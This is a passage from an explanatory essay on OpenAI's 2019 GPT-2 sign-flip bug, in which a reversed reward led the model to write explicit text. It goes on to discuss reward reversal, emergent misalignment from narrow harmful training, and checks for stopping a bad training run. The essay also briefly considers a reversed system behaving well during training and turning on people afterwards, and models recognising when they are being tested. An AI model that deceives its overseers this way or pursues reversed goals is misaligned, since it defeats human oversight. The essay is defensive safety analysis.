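It is also unclear what kind of judgments the reward model learned from. The paper says that labelers gave explicit text "very low ratings", but in the final design they only chose the best of four samples. The bug may date from the earlier version, which used ratings from 1 to 10, or the paper may use "ratings" loosely. Numerical ratings would make it easier to explain why explicit text scored lower than sad text, because labelers could have given it a 1. The argument about the signs is the same in both cases.

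The authors call the result "maximally bad output" but report no scores for the run and no comparison with other bad text. If the KL penalty was working, training did not push the policy only toward the lowest possible score, because it also kept the policy close to the reference model. In a forum thread titled *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, one commenter objects that GPT-2's output was "nowhere near maximally bad". That is right if "bad" means harmful. The paper's phrase is reasonable only as a description of short story continuations that broke the labelers' clearest rule.

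Safety motivated the wider research program, but the task in this run was to continue stories cheerfully, and the rule about offensive content was one line in the instructions. Some retellings add details that the paper doesn't support. For example, the description of Rational Animations' video *the true story of how gpt 2 became maximally lewd* (2024) presents the researchers as trying to make GPT-2 "as helpful and ethical as possible".

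The same description attributes the bug to the accidental flipping of "a single minus sign". The objective that best fits the result does differ from the intended one only in the sign in front of r. But the paper says the bug flipped two signs, and it doesn't show the code, so the single minus sign is a conjecture.

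## Could such an error do serious harm in a more capable system, and what would catch it?

The sign-flip run, part of an experiment in generating cheerful stories, did little known harm. OpenAI lost a training run, and any labelers reading the policy's output that night had unpleasant work. Sign errors are common in programming, but people in AI safety took notice of this one because the model competently pursued the reverse of its intended goal, whereas most such bugs just break the program.

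A poster on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, asked whether a bug like this could cause a "hyperexistential catastrophe", an outcome worse than human extinction, such as an AI system keeping people alive to torment them. The worry is that a system that has learned what people value also has the information needed to pursue the opposite, so one reversed sign might be enough, and a bug of this kind had already occurred at a major AI company.

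### The replies on LessWrong

The training run ended by itself while the authors slept. One commenter, who mistakenly said that OpenAI had switched the system off, argued that people would see such a problem and do the same. The argument still has some force, because anyone who read a handful of samples would have noticed the fault, and a model that writes 24-token story continuations can't stop anyone from deleting it.

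A second answer came from a commenter who had made this mistake many times and had always got a useless program. They argued that a system trained from scratch on a reversed goal would mostly fail to learn anything. This is plausible for a game-playing system, because losing on purpose takes little skill, but GPT-2 could already write before the reversed training began. The commenter acknowledged that the bug might be dangerous in a system that already knew a great deal about the world and was then given a goal as a program to follow literally, but doubted that anyone would build AI that way. Current training falls somewhere between the two cases. Developers start from a model with broad knowledge, but the reward changes its behavior gradually, and people can watch the change.

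Other commenters argued that only a nearly perfect system could cause the worst case. To bring about what people would hate most, an AI would need an accurate description of human values and would have to work flawlessly except for the flipped sign. With a cruder description, it would be more likely to kill everyone as a side effect. In the sign-flip run, a crude reward model was enough to reverse a narrow goal, and the policy learned to produce the text that labelers had been told to rate lowest. Identifying the worst possible state of the world would be much harder, and the run doesn't test whether a crude description would be enough for that.

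The harm also depends on which sign is flipped. One commenter gave the example of sorting forum comments by score. Reversing the sort order puts the most disliked comments on top, but counting upvotes as negative puts comments with no votes on top, which is odd but not the worst possible order. The commenter expected most sign errors in an AI system either to stop it working or to make it pursue an arbitrary goal, which could still lead to human extinction but not to anything worse.

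Several people offered probabilities. The commenter who expected a failure to learn put the chance that such a system, trained from scratch, would kill everyone before anyone noticed at under one in a million. Another person first put the chance of a fate worse than extinction at about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, then lowered it to roughly 1 in 30,000. These are personal guesses about different events, and nobody derived them from failure rates. The first commenter said they had stopped at one in a million because they distrusted smaller numbers, and would have given the same odds to a mugger's claim to be God.

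Participants also discussed errors after training. One cited Gwern's example of a programmer who changes the meaning of a true-or-false setting in a database, causing a system that is still learning to start working against its target. Optimists replied that careful developers would have checks for this. Others pointed out that many organizations with careful developers and automated tests still have disasters when all these safeguards fail at once.

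The original poster later asked whether a reversed system could behave well during training and turn against people afterwards. A commenter thought not, because deception takes skills that a system needs time to learn, and because developers were unlikely to build the skills first and add the goal later. That answer is less convincing now that developers apply reinforcement learning to models that are already very capable, and Christiano has warned that AI systems can recognize when someone is testing them. Even so, a reversed reward would be hard to hide during training, because it favors the bad behavior in every episode. A model that behaved well in case someone was looking would keep losing reward.

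### Keeping the worst outcomes out of the goal

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (last updated in 2017), the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that an advanced AI's design should be far from any design that would produce a fate worse than death. If a system contains an exact function V that measures how good each outcome is for people, a version that maximizes V differs by a single sign from one that maximizes −V. A blackmailer could also use V to choose a threat, since V is lowest for the outcome the system would do most to avoid.

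Yudkowsky considered adding a decoy to the system's goal but concluded that it would fail. The system would maximize U = V + W, where V is the intended goal and W makes some harmless event, such as a certain string of characters appearing on a piece of paper, the worst thing that can happen. If the sign were reversed, the system would fill the universe with such pieces of paper, which is no worse than ordinary extinction. But an AI able to design its own successor would see that the event is a danger only because W singles it out, and would leave W out of the successor. The AI might keep W if the event would sometimes happen anyway, but W would then need a small enough weight that the system didn't spend all its effort preventing it.

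He preferred to give an early system a limited task and never describe human values to it in full. The system would avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved, so it would not need a list of the worst ones. If it learned from labeled examples, people would give the same "bad" label to death and to anything worse, so reversing its goal would not single out the worst outcomes.

The instructions for the happy-continuation task did the opposite by telling labelers to rate explicit text below sad text. The earlier made-up example with four continuations and a working KL penalty shows the benefit and the risk of that rule.

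| Reward for explicit text | Explicit share with the correct sign | Explicit share with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| −3, well below neutral text | 0.002% | 98% |
| 0, the same as neutral text | 0.9% | 12% |

If everything that isn't cheerful got the same label, the reversed policy would write mostly neutral text. But the correctly trained policy would write explicit text about 400 times as often as under the stricter rule. A company selling a chatbot would be very unlikely to accept that increase to guard against a bug it doesn't expect.

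A reader's comment under Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a copy of the same article, raises the harder problem that value is comparative, so it is difficult to learn what people like without learning what they dislike. This is clearly true of reward models, which learn only from comparisons. Another reader objected that a system with no notion of fates worse than death would have no basis for choosing between extinction and something worse.

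A LessWrong user described another idea, which they credited to the researcher Stuart Armstrong. Let U score outcomes from 0 to 1, let X be a trivial feature that the system can set to 1 or −1, and have the system maximize X × U. The system does best by setting X to 1 and bringing about the best outcome. If a bug flips the sign of the product, it does best by setting X to −1 and bringing about the same outcome. This would protect against the bug that OpenAI seems to have had. It would not help if the reward model learned from reversed labels, because U itself would then be highest for bad outcomes.

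### The same bug in current training

The 2019 model apparently stayed fluent only because the KL term happened to change sign twice and so still worked as a penalty. Many current recipes have no KL term. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and that the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set its coefficient, β, to zero. The open-instruct training code, however, still has a small fixed penalty.

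Without a KL term, a single reversed sign turns the reward r into −r and adds no bonus for strange text. The policy might stay fluent even without a KL penalty, because reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the policy writes, and at first it writes fluent text. Lambert cites research in which training on a model's own samples tended to find a high-reward solution close to the starting model. In one bug-free run without a KL penalty, the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept increasing over about a million episodes.

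The claim that the same would hold for a reversed reward is an inference, and the 2019 experiments give a reason to doubt it. The policy trained to maximize the Amazon review classifier's score without a penalty also learned from its own samples, and it still ended up producing gibberish. Whether a reversed reward model would score gibberish as highly as that classifier did probably depends on the model.

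Many rewards now come from automatic checks, such as whether an answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Reversing such a check would reward any failure. A LessWrong commenter argued that a program-writing successor to GPT-2 with a reversed reward would write garbage and be mostly harmless. Checks that give only 1 or 0 support that view, because a harmful answer would earn no more reward than a merely wrong one.

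Learning would also slow down quickly. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, all the scores are equal and there is nothing to reinforce. With eight answers per question and only 1% of answers still correct, 92% of groups would provide no learning signal. The model would most likely still write fluently, give wrong answers and differ little from the model before this training.

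Mistakes in this kind of code still happen. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that faulty ways of calculating the KL penalty's effect on training have spread to widely used public libraries. One fault is to put log(π/ρ) directly into the loss and let the software differentiate it. The penalty is there in the code, but averaged over the policy's samples its gradient is

Σ_y π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = ∇ 1 = 0

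so on average it does nothing to hold the policy back. Of the three faulty arrangements that the researchers tested, two made training unstable or made it collapse, while the third trained stably. That last case is a warning against assuming that a wrong term in the objective will always make itself obvious.

### Does bad training stay narrow?

OpenAI did not report whether the sign-flip model had changed in any way beyond its stories. Later research suggests that training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on programming answers that contained security holes. The models then gave toxic or otherwise troubling answers to general questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.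 Training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material.

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, looked for the same effect in reward models, a setting closer to the 2019 bug. They further trained two strong public reward models, each on 1,000 pairs of answers from one field, either medical or financial advice. Each pair had a sound answer and a plausible but harmful one, and the researchers reversed the labels so that the harmful answer counted as better. They then tested the models on new pairs from seven other fields, including law, sports and home repair. These are the results for the model based on Llama.

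| Extra training | Prefers the harmful answer in other fields | Score on RewardBench 2, a standard test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 83.8 |
| Reversed medical labels | 86.0% | 78.5 |
| Reversed financial labels | 97.3% | 79.0 |

As a control, they trained the same model to prefer the more polite of two sound medical answers. It chose harmful advice about 8% of the time in the other fields, so further training causes some damage by itself, but the reversed labels caused most of it. The effect was also weaker on questions less like the training data. On Betley and colleagues' open-ended questions, the two altered models preferred the harmful answer 17% and 37% of the time.

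Language models trained on the same data moved less. The Llama model assigned a higher probability to the harmful answer in 25% of pairs before training and in 54% to 71% afterward, depending on the method. Its written answers changed even less. Puri and Prakash judged between 1.2% and 8% of answers misaligned after the model was trained to imitate the harmful text, and none of 800 after it was trained on the preference pairs.

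The reward model could probably already distinguish sound advice from harmful advice, and training changed which it scored higher, because a thousand examples are probably too few to teach a model to recognize harm in seven fields they don't cover. This supports the premise of the LessWrong worry, at least for ordinary bad advice. The experiment is closer to a bug that reverses labels than to OpenAI's bug, which reversed the reward model's output but left what it had learned intact. The experiment also measured scores on prepared texts, and a policy trained against such a reward model might behave differently.

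The KL penalty may also help keep the effects of bad training narrow. Puri and Prakash cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that a model trained with a KL term can learn harmful behavior in one field without becoming harmful more generally, although training produces the general change more easily. Recipes without the penalty may therefore have lost this protection.

### Stopping a bad run

OpenAI suggested giving labelers an equivalent of the Andon cord on Toyota's assembly lines, which any worker can pull to signal a fault and stop the line. Any labeler could then have stopped the training. This would probably have worked on the sign-flip run if labelers were seeing fresh samples, because explicit continuations of innocent stories are hard to miss. But labelers would have needed instructions to report a pattern, because rejecting explicit text, even all night, was already their job.

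The cord, which lets labelers stop training, doesn't help when training is offline or relies on automatic checks, because no labelers are working while the policy learns. Labelers also won't stop a run over behavior they don't consider a fault. For example, those who preferred copied summaries would have had no reason to stop the run that produced them.

Simpler checks would have caught the bug sooner. One is to run a happy continuation and an explicit one through the training code before training and confirm that the happy one gets the higher reward. The test has to use the reward that PPO receives, because the reward model's scores were correct. This test can't check the sign of the KL term, which is zero at the start of training. Checking that sign requires a policy that has already moved away from the reference model. With the reward model's score switched off, further training should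 bring the policy back toward the reference model.

Reading samples early in the run also works. If a tenth of the policy's output is explicit, 20 random samples have an 88% chance of including at least one explicit text. At 1%, the chance is only 18%, so someone has to keep reading samples as training continues. Graphs are a poor substitute for reading samples. Lambert notes that practitioners watch the KL divergence because a very large value usually means a bug, but in the sign-flip run a working penalty would have kept it at an ordinary level. The reversed reward would also have risen, as it does in a normal run.

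One LessWrong commenter pointed out that computing time is too expensive for developers to pause training whenever they go to bed, but AI agents can now monitor it while they sleep. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well its agents handle different kinds of research work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports an estimated success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. The 79% is a rate of completed tasks, not the share of bugs that agents catch. An agent would easily have recognized the 2019 failure if it read the samples, but it might have reported a healthy run if it saw only the graphs.

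*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out OpenAI's safeguards from research to release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI can now halt the output of a research job's model within 35 seconds of an order. Monitoring also stops a job automatically if it detects that the model has reached the internet. Neither measure would have helped in 2019 unless someone had noticed the model's stories, because the halt requires an order and the model never reached the internet.

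OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That documentation could include a test of the reward's sign, which would take little effort. The 2019 bug was introduced when the code was reorganized, so the test would have helped only if someone had repeated it after that change.
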